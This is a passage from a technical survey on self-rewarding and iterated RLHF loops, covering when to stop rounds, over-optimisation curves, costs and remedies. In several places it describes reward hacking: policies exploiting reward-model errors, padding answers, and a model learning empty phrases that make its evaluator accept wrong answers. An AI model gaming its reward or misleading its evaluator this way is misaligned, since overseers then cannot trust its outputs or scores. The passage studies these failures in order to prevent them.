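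Even a curve that fits well cannot predict a decline, because every predicted gain is positive when r lies between zero and one. After two rounds of DICE, the formula would have predicted a further gain of 0.4 points for Zephyr, but its score fell by 6.7. A developer can therefore use the estimate to decide that another round is not worth running, but not to establish that it is safe. The exponential curves of the solver–verifier model also cannot predict a decline.

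### What another round costs

The cost of a round depends mainly on retraining. Huang and colleagues estimate that SER costs about 10 cents per example, compared with 67 cents for labelling everything by hand. Nearly all of the 10 cents is for human labels on 15% of the data. Labelling an example with the reward model costs about 0.013 cents, so three rounds of labelling cost about 0.04 cents and a fourth would add little. The estimate leaves out retraining, which they describe as comparable to training on the full dataset.

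SSRM's figures allow a rough estimate of the missing part. One pass over 700,000 pairs took 128 GPU-hours for Llama 3 8B, so the third round, with about 352,000 pairs, took about 64. That training would cost about $260 at the $4.10 per GPU-hour that Huang and colleagues assume for a different and generally faster chip. Labelling the 656,000 unlabelled pairs at Huang and colleagues' price adds about $90. The whole round therefore costs about $350, roughly the price of 500 human comparisons. It raised the average score by 1.41 points.

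That is far less than the $2,700 for a held-out set of 4,000 human comparisons. So for a fixed-pool loop of this size, computing cost is a poor reason to stop early, and a shortage of outside labels is a better one. Computing cost matters more for larger models and for loops that generate and score many new answers in each round.

### Caps in published work

Most published loops end after two to four rounds, but often for no stated reason.

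| Source | Rounds after the starting model | What set the number |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 3 | Preset, no reason given |
| Yuan and colleagues | 2 | Preset, no reason given |
| Huang and colleagues | 3 | Stopping rule based on the supply of usable pairs |
| Lin and colleagues | 4 | Small gains on the test benchmarks |
| Ahuja and colleagues | 3 or 4 | First fall in the validation score |

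Yuan and colleagues count the seed model as the first of their three iterations, so only two rounds used the model's own verdicts. The second round raised the win rate by 5.1 points, almost as much as the 5.4 points gained in the first. Accuracy on held-out human rankings was also still rising, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. These scores give no reason to think a third round would have been useless. People who cite the paper as evidence for a limit of three rounds are relying on habit, since Yuan and colleagues list the effect of more rounds as an open question.

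Budget is a more honest reason for a cap, if the developer states it. *Wnuan* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions about a company's internal documents. Its validation accuracy rose from 58.4% to 75.4% in the first 100 updates, to 77.4% by update 200 and to 78.0% by update 327, when the run was stopped because of shrinking gains and the computing budget. The decision to stop is similar for rounds of self-labelling, although these were updates within one training run. Only about half of the rise in the total reward came from accuracy. A third came from more answers following the required format, and by the end all of them did. A minimum gain should therefore apply to accuracy rather than to the total reward.

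The strongest evidence for where to set a cap is a run on similar data that continued well past its peak, as the 15-round mathematics run did. Three rounds with rising scores don't show where the peak is. Even with a longer run, the best length depends on label quality. In the mathematics experiments of *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a model trained on correct labels improved until about step 600, while one trained entirely on wrong labels peaked near step 200 and then got worse. A cap based on the first run would have let the second train for about three times as long as it should have.

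The cap also has to be at least the expected best round plus the patience. If a developer expects the third round to be the best and wants a patience of two, the loop needs at least five rounds to confirm the peak. A cap of three would end the loop before the stopping rule could trigger. A cap of six would allow for a peak one round later than expected.

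## Optimising a language model against the self-trained reward model

After the last round of self-labelling, the reward model stays fixed and the policy trains against it. Too much training at this stage leads the policy to answers that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues give an example from best-of-n sampling, using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34.

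The gold score on a single prompt is erratic. With 30,000 answers to choose from, the pick was a pothole, and the gold score was back up at 0.55. But averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rises and then falls smoothly.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted their curves to GPT-3 models in 2022, and later work still builds on them. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting policy. The gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, is then

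R(d) = d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Both coefficients are fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

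The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β · log d − β, which is zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

At that distance α − β · log d equals β, so the height of the peak is βd.

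If α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, then α/β − 1 is 2.33, the peak is at d = 10.3, and the KL divergence there is 10.3², or about 106 nats. A better reward model might have a β of 0.25.

| Method | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 nats | 3.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 20.1 | 403 nats | 5.0 |
| Best-of-n | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 nats (n ≈ 43) | 0.8 |
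| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.0 nats (n ≈ 147) | 1.0 |

In this example, lowering β by a sixth nearly quadruples the KL divergence at which the reinforcement-learning peak occurs and raises the peak by about 60%. A policy that trains far enough will still pass the peak. Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they enlarged the reward model. For reinforcement learning, α stayed roughly constant and β fell smoothly. Enlarging the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak.

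The reinforcement-learning curve is also fairly flat around its peak. Whatever the values of α and β, a policy stopped at half the peak's KL divergence gets 95% of the maximum gold reward, compared with 92% at twice the peak's KL and 61% at four times. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses less gold reward than stopping late by the same factor, and it saves computing time.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random errors in the reward model are not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above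 average on the proxy then has a gold score one point above average, on average. Raising the proxy reward would therefore still raise the gold reward, but by only half as much.

Self-labelling can average out some of a reward model's random errors, but a fixed pool of answers contains none of the unusual ones that the policy will later write. Self-training could therefore raise accuracy on the held-out set while barely moving the point at which true reward peaks during policy optimisation. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have fitted over-optimisation curves to a self-trained reward model.

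### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised the gold reward, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL budget and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, no policy can gain more than

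σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit comes from the KL budget and has the same square-root shape as the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ · √(2 log N) above the mean. A KL budget much larger than log(pM) therefore brings no more gain and only risks over-optimisation.

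The bound holds however the developer uses the comparisons, so it also covers a reward model that labels more pairs itself. In this simple model, pseudo-labels can help a policy get closer to the ceiling but cannot raise it. The ceiling falls slowly as human labels become scarcer. With p = 1, cutting the number of comparisons from 100,000 to 15,000 lowers it by only 8%. That fits the small gap Huang and colleagues found between using 15% of the human labels and using all of them, although real reward models also generalise from one answer to another, which the simple model does not allow.

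Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. They only selected or reweighted answers from the starting policy and did not train a new policy. The formula's KL budgets, around 12 nats for 100,000 comparisons, are far too small for reinforcement learning, which uses KL much less efficiently.

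Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning to results from methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic fit. In self-rewarding loops that train with DPO, quality can therefore peak and then fall within a round, as well as decline from one round to the next.

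### Four rounds with fresh labels

If the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, an obvious remedy is to collect labels for those answers and retrain it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their own formula. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, their gains add up to

k · (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k).

In the example with β = 0.3 and d = 10.3, splitting the run into four rounds would add 0.3 · 10.3 · log 4, or 4.3, to the gold reward, more than doubling it. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that each policy continues from the last. It also predicts unlimited gains as k grows, so it must be wrong for large enough k.

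Wolf and colleagues tested iterated RLHF in 2025, comparing three design choices. Their simulated judge was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the policy had 410 million. In each of four rounds, they collected fresh labels for 1,000 prompts and trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and one with four.

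| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest pairs only; a sample of equal size from all rounds; all pairs pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Reward function | Latest reward model; average or lowest score of all reward models so far; one model with averaged weights | Little difference for small reward models |
| Starting policy | Supervised checkpoint; last round's policy; a blend of the two | The supervised checkpoint was most robust |

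In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the model's KL divergence from the supervised checkpoint (the model fine-tuned on worked examples, before any reinforcement learning) exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point, however the researchers combined the data. Pooling had its clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. Most methods improved little after the third round, and every method still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

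Part of the improvement could come from having more data. The first reward model had only 1,000 pairs, fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to learn much. But the versions that used only the latest pairs, or a sample of the same size, also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. So new labels on the current policy's answers seem to have helped even when the amount of data stayed the same, and adding more data helped further.

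Combining reward models was less useful than pooling the data. With 70 million parameters, averaging the models' scores or weights did no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, taking the average or lowest score came close to the results of pooling by the fourth round. Both score-based methods require running every past reward model during policy training, so pooling the data is the simpler choice at this scale.

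#### Policies that do not recover

When each round started from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The reward model had improved in the meantime, but the policy could no longer benefit much from it. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that after long optimisation the policy writes nearly the same answer every time, which leaves reinforcement learning few alternatives to reward.

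Blending the last policy's weights with the weights it started from worked better. The gold reward rose steadily over the rounds, and rose more with the larger reward model, but blending could not recover the seeds that had over-optimised badly. Restarting from the supervised checkpoint avoids this problem because only the reward model and the data carry over. However, each round then has to train the policy from the beginning and loses anything useful the last policy learned.

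These results suggest that continuing from the last policy is only safe if each round stops early. They don't refute Gao and colleagues' estimate, which assumes each round stops after a short distance, because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps every time, often well past the peak.

#### What average scores miss

The usual check for over-optimisation compares the average proxy score with the average gold score. Wolf and colleagues added a comparison of the whole distributions. They first rescale both sets of scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because shifting or stretching all the scores doesn't change which policy is best. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

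MMD² = average k(proxy, proxy) + average k(gold, gold) − 2 · average k(proxy, gold).

Here k measures the similarity of two scores. It is 1 if they are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. The averages are over pairs of different scores from the sets named in the brackets. If the two distributions are the same, the MMD is zero, apart from sampling error.

Suppose the proxy gives half of the answers +1 and the other half −1, while the gold model gives nine in ten answers +0.33 and one in ten −3. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but a tenth of the answers are terrible by the gold scores, and the proxy scores don't show this. With the kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the squared MMD between the two sets is 0.28.

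In the experiments, the MMD fell early in policy training and then rose again at high KL in every round, with the fastest rise in the first round. The distributions of proxy and gold scores were moving apart in ways that the averages didn't fully show. However, the MMD ignores which answer received which score. If the proxy gave +1 to every answer that the gold model scored −1, and −1 to every answer that it scored +1, the two distributions could still be identical. A low MMD therefore doesn't show that the two models rank answers in the same order, which has to be checked separately.

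#### Why a closed loop cannot expect the same

The improvement in these experiments depended on the outside judge. If a policy has learned to pad its answers with empty phrases because the reward model gives padding high scores, the judge marks those answers down, and the next reward model learns to score padding lower. A reward model that labelled the same answers itself would mark them up, since it already scores them highest. The improvement over four rounds therefore doesn't justify more rounds of self-labelling.

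Even fresh labels don't guarantee success. Wolf and colleagues point out that a convergence theorem for such feedback loops requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's answers, and PPO generally violates this condition. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that iterated RLHF can reinforce the errors it should correct. The policy determines which answers the reward model learns from next, but ordinary training doesn't account for this influence. In the paper's small simulations with a known true reward, the policy first approached the best answer and then drifted away, mostly when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

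Their remedy adds a correction to each answer's score, which in its simplest form is the change in that score since the last retraining. If new labels have just lowered an answer's score, the reward model had probably overrated it, and the correction lowers it further. They tested a version for preference pairs on a Llama policy with a billion parameters. It won 242 comparisons against standard iterated RLHF and lost 201, with 374 ties. A version with direct access to the simulated judge won 440 and lost 256. These results show that the correction helps, but they are weaker evidence that standard training had collapsed, because neither policy was compared with the starting model. The correction also depends on outside labels, since in a closed loop a score may fall even if the reward model hadn't overrated the answer.

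Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offer an option for developers who can't buy new labels. As the policy changes, they retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers the current policy is likely to write. On summarisation and chatbot data, this produced better policies than standard RLHF. Unlike self-labelling, the method still relies on human labels each time it retrains the reward model, but reweighting can't supply human judgements about kinds of answer missing from the old data.

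### Policies trained on SER's reward models

Huang and colleagues trained policies on their self-trained reward models, using PPO on HH-RLHF and Stack Overflow. GPT-4o judged each pair of answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. On HH-RLHF, every policy trained with SER beat the fine-tuned model it started from. Policies trained on more accurate reward models generally did better. For Mistral 7B, where SER's reward model had slightly beaten full labelling, its policy also won slightly more often. On Stack Overflow, SER's policies did somewhat better than those trained with full labelling.

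Huang and colleagues' results are useful evidence that self-training can produce a reward model good enough to train a policy with, but they don't show how far a policy can safely be optimised against it. They evaluated the finished policies, and their training curve shows proxy reward, which levelled off after about 1,200 steps. Gold reward could have peaked before that point or still have been rising.

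The reported KL target of 0.1 doesn't show how far the policies were optimised either, because the paper doesn't say whether it limits the distance from the starting policy or the change in a single update. If it limits the total distance, the policies barely moved and were probably far from a peak. If it limits each update, they may have moved much further.

Huang and colleagues also give a theorem that PPO ends up close to the best possible policy if the reward model's error is small. If every score is within ε of the truth, the policy with the highest proxy reward can be at most 2ε worse than the truly best policy, because the reward model can overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. But this assumption has to hold even for the strange answers that a policy finds only after long training, and over-optimisation happens because the error on those answers is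 large. An accuracy of 70% on ordinary held-out pairs doesn't show that the error on them is small.

SER never fed the policy's answers back into the loop. The paper says that a stronger policy could supply better answers for the reward model to label, but that PPO was too expensive to try this. SER's results therefore don't show what would happen if training alternated between the reward model and the policy.

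### When to stop training the policy

#### A KL budget

The simplest limit is a maximum KL divergence from the starting policy. Setting this limit directly is better than relying on the strength of the KL penalty, because self-training can change the scale of the scores. With a penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R/strength), where R is the answer's score. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, their scores differ by one point and the penalty strength is 0.5. The policy will then choose the higher-scoring answer 7.4 times as often as the other. If self-labelling has widened the gap to two points, the same penalty lets this ratio rise to 55, although the ranking hasn't changed and the reward model may be no more accurate.

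A strong penalty can also reduce performance, as it noticeably did at the strength of 0.2 that Coste and colleagues needed to stop a single reward model from being over-optimised with noisy labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

A short trial run can help to choose the budget. Dividing the reinforcement-learning curve by d gives

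R/d = α − β · log d,

which is a straight line in log d, so two measurements of true quality are enough to estimate both coefficients. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gold reward is 2.34 at 16 nats and 2.91 at 49 nats, and the line through these points puts the peak at 106 nats. The estimate is fragile. If the second measurement is 5% too low, the peak appears to lie at 69 nats, and if it is 5% too high, at 185. Because the curve is flat near the top, stopping at either would still give at least 95% of the maximum, provided that the formula holds. In Wolf and colleagues' first round the decline was steep enough to wipe out the whole gain, so a developer should treat the lower end of the range as the budget.

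#### Held-out judgements

People should judge whether the policy has passed its peak, or at least a judge that the policy isn't training against should. The developer can set aside a few hundred prompts and have each checkpoint's answers compared with those of the starting policy. With 400 comparisons, which cost about $270 at Huang and colleagues' price, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Each checkpoint needs new judgements because its answers will be different, whereas the labels for testing a reward model can be reused.

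In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping training after such scores fall twice in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. They tested this rule on a simulated computing platform where 60% of RLHF runs peaked and then declined, while the rest kept improving. The rule stopped 99% of the declining runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped were declining. Stopping every RLHF run at a fixed point also stopped all the declining ones, but over 40% of the runs it stopped were still improving. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off missed more than 60% of the declining runs, since the loss also levels off in improving runs.

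The simulator's curves follow the pattern that the rule looks for, so the rule will perform worse on real runs. Measurement noise alone can trigger the rule. If quality has levelled off, three successive scores will be in descending order one time in six, and about half of all runs with six checks will contain at least one such sequence. Stopping early for this reason does little harm if the best checkpoint has been saved. Checking too rarely is worse. Zhang and colleagues found that the rule saved less than 1% of the planned computation with one check per 30% of the run.

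#### Warnings that need no labels

Between these checks, easier measurements can show that the policy is starting to produce unfamiliar kinds of answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that compresses each answer into a small set of internal features. It then measures how far the policy's answers lie from those of the starting policy in this feature space, and flags an answer as an outlier if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model consistently appeared as outliers. The share of outliers should start near 1%, and a clear rise is a reason to pause training and collect judgements.

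However, an unusual answer isn't necessarily bad, and a policy can exploit a bias without straying far from its usual style. In a self-trained reward model, the features also partly reflect the pseudo-labels, and nobody has shown that the signal works equally well in such a model.

*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cruder warning to discard unpromising settings, ending a run if the KL divergence grows by more than a set proportion for several steps in a row. This catches a policy that changes too quickly but misses one that drifts slowly past its peak.

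#### Before the next round begins

In a loop that alternates between training the reward model and the policy, the developer has to choose a checkpoint at the end of every round for two separate purposes, one of which is to start the next round's policy training. For that purpose, Wolf and colleagues' results favour the supervised checkpoint or, failing that, a checkpoint from before the peak, because a policy that has lost its variety may never recover it.

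The other purpose of policy training is to produce answers for the next round of labelling, and when to stop depends on who labels them. With an outside judge, some over-optimised answers are useful, because the judge's labels correct the last reward model's mistakes when the next one is trained. Wolf and colleagues' best configuration learned from such answers in every round. If the reward model labels the answers itself, it labels the over-optimised ones as good and then trains on those labels. In that case, policy training should stop well before the estimated peak, and people should judge a sample of the new answers before the reward model trains on any of them.

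## Keeping a longer run on course

Returning to the best saved model undoes the damage from extra rounds, but repeating the same loop from there will probably lead to the same decline. To get more useful rounds, a developer has to change where the labels come from or how strongly the model trains on them. Most experiments with such changes used mathematics or logic problems with known answers, which make success easy to measure. It is uncertain how well the changes would work for preferences.

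### Adding a few outside labels

Rentschler and Roberts repeated the long run in which the model learned to make its evaluator say "Yes", but showed the evaluator the correct answer for some of the problems. On those problems, the model could no longer use empty phrases to get a wrong answer accepted. Very little of this help was needed. Accuracy stayed level when the evaluator saw the answer for 10% of the problems, and declined slightly when it saw the answer for 1%.

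The logarithmic reward may explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose empty phrases raise the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99%, which adds 0.10 to the reward. An evaluator given the correct answer might assign a wrong solution a probability of only 0.1%, a penalty of 6.9. One such penalty cancels the gain on about 70 other problems. If 10% of problems come with answers, there are only nine others for each one, so the penalty outweighs the gain. At 1% there are 99, and the gain is still slightly larger. However, the experiment covered only one small model on school mathematics, where the correct answer is a single number and therefore more reliable than a human verdict on two answers.

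Raising the final accuracy takes many more labels than preventing a collapse. Huang and colleagues raised SER's accuracy on HH-RLHF from 68.56% to 71.83% by starting with 60% of the human labels instead of 15%. On a dataset of this size, the difference is about 34,500 labels, which would cost roughly $23,000, or $7,000 per percentage point gained. They did not train a model on 60% of the labels without self-training, so it is unclear how much self-training contributed. All the labels were available from the start, so the result doesn't show whether adding labels later can reverse a decline that has already begun.

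### Choosing which labels to buy

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied how to use a limited labelling budget. They trained three Qwen3 models on competition mathematics, with majority votes as pseudo-labels and true answers for 20% of the problems. They first confirmed that wrong pseudo-labels were the main cause of collapse by showing that training stayed stable when they removed only those labels.

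Some wrong labels do more damage than others. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem and divides the difference by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training favours or discourages that answer. The value of a label is then the distance between two lists of advantages:

gap = ‖A_true − A_pseudo‖.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem: five are "12", two are "15" and one is "9". The majority vote rewards "12". If the correct answer is 15, the gap is 5.3. If it is 20, which the model never wrote, the true label rewards none of the answers and the gap is only 2.8. A label is therefore most useful when the model sometimes writes the right answer but the majority vote picks a wrong one.

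Calculating the gap requires the correct answer, so the paper's method, CARE, uses estimates from two small neural networks trained on the labels bought so far. The first estimates how reliable each majority vote is, and CARE keeps the votes with the highest estimates as pseudo-labels. The second estimates the gap for the remaining problems, and CARE buys labels for those with the largest estimated gap and drops the rest. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics tests.

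| Labels | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true labels, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true labels, most uncertain problems | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% true labels, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true labels | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Buying labels at random, or for the problems where the votes were most divided, did hardly better than buying none, and most of those runs still collapsed. Both methods did better when Wang and colleagues trained only on the bought labels, without the pseudo-labels. CARE's advantage therefore comes partly from discarding pseudo-labels. With the 4B model, it worked best when it kept pseudo-labels for only a quarter of the problems and discarded more than half.

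This seems to conflict with the experiment in which 1% of the answers nearly prevented a collapse, but the two runs probably failed in different ways. Empty phrases are a single trick that works on every problem, so penalising them on a few problems discourages them everywhere. Wrong majority votes are mostly separate mistakes, so correcting one does little for the others. A reward model with a growing length bias is more like the run with empty phrases, while one that has learned thousands of unrelated errors is more like the run with wrong votes.

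The choice between preference pairs should depend on how likely each label is to be wrong and whether other pairs share the mistake. The gap itself doesn't help with this choice, because with the logarithmic penalty, correcting a hard label changes the slope from p − 1 to p, a difference of exactly 1 for every pair.

### When to add outside data

Sun and colleagues conclude that it matters little when a self-training run receives outside data. In their experiment with answers from DeepSeek-V3, they compared three schedules for the same number of answers: all in the first round, an equal share in every round, or all in the eighth. The best and worst schedules differed by 0.5 to 2.2 points.

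Timing made the largest difference for Llama 3.2 3B on the MATH problems. The model reached 49.2% with self-training alone, 51.3% with late outside answers and 53.5% with early ones, so using them early about doubled the gain over self-training alone. One reason may be that a problem kept its outside answer for all later rounds, so early answers had more rounds to help.

The theory behind the conclusion assumes a small, fixed amount of outside data that is equally helpful in every round, which may not hold in a run that has gone wrong. DeepSeek-V3 supplied complete answers, which can reintroduce solutions the model no longer writes. Labelling can only select among the answers the model still produces, and after several rounds of sharpening there may be no good ones left. This is a reason to buy labels early in a self-rewarding loop. Waiting is less risky with a fixed pool, because the answers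 don't disappear.

### Two models that label for each other

If outside labels are too expensive, a second model can provide feedback instead, and it may at least make different mistakes. In Co-RL, two models that share no parameters attempt the same problems, and each is rewarded for matching the other's majority answer. Yang and colleagues report average gains of 3.0 to 7.9 points over the untrained models on seven text benchmarks, and 0.8 to 2.0 points over the best alternative without labels.

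In their simplified theory, which treats all wrong answers as one, training two models on each other's votes can help or harm. Suppose one model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the other 70%. The first would drift towards the wrong answer if trained on its own votes. If the models are trained on each other's votes, both end up with the right answer, because the second gives it more often (70%) than the first gives the wrong one (60%). If the second model had started at 55%, both would have ended up wrong, although the second would probably have kept the right answer if trained alone.

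Two models that start with the same mistake cannot correct each other. In the experiments, two models from the same family soon agreed on most answers, while models from different families continued to disagree and were more accurate for most of the training. Yang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 reword the problems for one of the models, to make the two models' errors less alike. The method requires training a second model, but it can be smaller than the first.

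Rentschler and Roberts saw a collapse even with four evaluators, so a separate judge is not enough of a safeguard. Their evaluators read the whole solution and could be misled by its wording. In Co-RL only the final answer counts, so persuasive wording does not raise the reward. Preference tasks, however, rarely have a final answer to compare. Two reward models could label pairs for each other, but they might still share a bias towards long answers, especially if both learned from the same seed labels.

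### Training the judge with reference solutions

A model often misses an error in its own solution but can find it when it is also given a correct solution. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses this difference to train a judge. One copy of the model is given the problem, an attempt and the reference solution, and writes a verdict with feedback. A second copy is given only the problem and the attempt, and learns to produce the same response as the first. The second copy is also rewarded when its verdict is correct.

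Wu and Raghunathan tested the judge by letting it guide Qwen3-8B through up to 20 revisions of each solution. On problems that the model had solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, the final success rate was 27.4% with the trained judge and 20.6% with an untrained one. The untrained judge's scores rose from one revision to the next while accuracy did not improve, a smaller-scale version of the problem in self-rewarding loops. When the two judges accepted the same share of solutions, the trained judge's acceptances were correct three to five times as often. Training on correct verdicts alone helped only marginally, so most of the benefit came from learning to explain what was wrong.

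The method still needs a reference solution and a true answer for every training problem, although the finished judge works without them. Wu and Raghunathan also used the judge's feedback to train the model that writes the solutions. After 20 revisions, that model reached 43.3%, compared with 39.4% when it gave itself feedback without a reference solution. The self-feedback version was still rewarded for matching the true answer, so the comparison shows the value of reference solutions but not whether the loop would work without outside labels.

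For preferences, the closest equivalent to a reference solution is probably a person's written reasons for choosing one answer over another. These reasons take more work to collect than a verdict alone, and people may give different reasons for the same choice.

### Softening the labels

Another way to limit the damage from wrong labels is to train on them less firmly. CREAM does this by comparing the current model with the one from the round before. Both rank the same five answers to each prompt, and the loop calculates the share of answer pairs that they put in the same order. If they agree on eight of the ten possible pairs for every prompt, this share, C, is 0.8. Training then uses

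C · loss(best over worst) + (1 − C) · loss(worst over best).

This is the same as a soft label of 80% for the best answer, so training stops widening the gap once the model gives that answer a probability of 80%.

The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, after two rounds on the five question sets where self-rewarding had lowered Llama 2's score.

| Labels | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
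| Before self-rewarding | 80.24 | 49.35 |
| Hard labels from the model | 80.71 | 40.08 |
| Softened by a fixed amount | 81.29 | 49.95 |
| Softened by agreement (CREAM) | 83.37 | 50.51 |
| Labels from an outside reward model | 82.12 | 59.35 |

For Llama 2, softening prevented a loss of nine points but raised the starting score by only about one point, while outside labels raised it by ten. A fixed amount of softening did nearly as well as CREAM, though Wang and colleagues had to search for the best value. For Llama 3, measuring the agreement was clearly worthwhile. Wang and colleagues also report that CREAM helped prevent a decline in longer runs of up to five rounds. These results all come from models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

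CREAM averages agreement over all prompts, so a single number softens every label in a round, including those on which the current model and its predecessor fully agree. The softening also weakens as the loop settles. At 92% agreement, which Llama 3 reached, the labels are almost hard again, and a mistake that both models share gets nearly full weight. For Llama 2, comparing the current model with an outside reward model instead of its predecessor raised accuracy after one round from 48.8% to 50.2%.

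On mathematics problems, *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) treats every distinct answer the model writes as a possible label, rather than only the majority answer, and gives more weight to answers with more votes. Suppose 16 attempts split ten, four and two among three answers. With a bell-shaped weighting curve centred on full agreement and a width of 0.5, the answers get weights of 58%, 25% and 17%. A correct minority answer can therefore still earn some reward.

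RESTRAIN also treats every attempt as wrong, and discourages them all, if no answer gets at least three of the 16 votes. It gives less weight to problems on which the starting model was inconsistent. Yu and colleagues calculate these weights once, before training, because if the model updated them during training, they could rise with its overconfidence. Fixed weights worked better in their comparison, as fixed labels had in ConsistRM.

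They then removed one part at a time from a run with Qwen3-4B-Base and measured average accuracy on six mathematics and science tests.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 38.0% |
| Plain majority voting | 42.2% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% |
| Without weighting the pseudo-labels | 37.5% |
| Without penalising scattered votes | 42.1% |
| Without weighting the problems | 47.7% |
| True labels | 51.4% |

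Without weighted pseudo-labels, training collapsed and the model ended up slightly worse than it had started. Giving every distinct answer the same weight made it collapse even sooner, so soft labels are not enough unless their weights reflect how likely each label is to be right.

The near-tie with true labels depends heavily on one science test, on which RESTRAIN scored 80.9% and training on true labels gave 73.7%. On the four mathematics tests, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1% and training on true labels 49.0%. RESTRAIN is also sensitive to its settings. Doubling the penalty for scattered votes, or applying it below five votes instead of three, lowered accuracy. A developer without labelled problems would have trouble finding the right values. The closest counterpart for a reward model is to sample several verdicts on each pair and use the vote share as a soft label, so that a five-to-three split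 becomes a label of 62.5%.

### Keeping answers from earlier rounds

Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 gives an early example of the risk of discarding old data. In the first rounds of RLHF, Meta trained each new version only on the best answers from the version before it. The model improved overall, but the third version had become worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reported that this solved the problem, but gave no figures.

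The loss occurred even though people were still supplying new preference labels, so outside labels don't by themselves prevent forgetting. Accumulating data protects against forgetting in theory too. In a self-labelling loop, old answers and human labels are safe to keep, but old pseudo-labels can carry mistakes into later rounds, as in SER.

### The gap that remains

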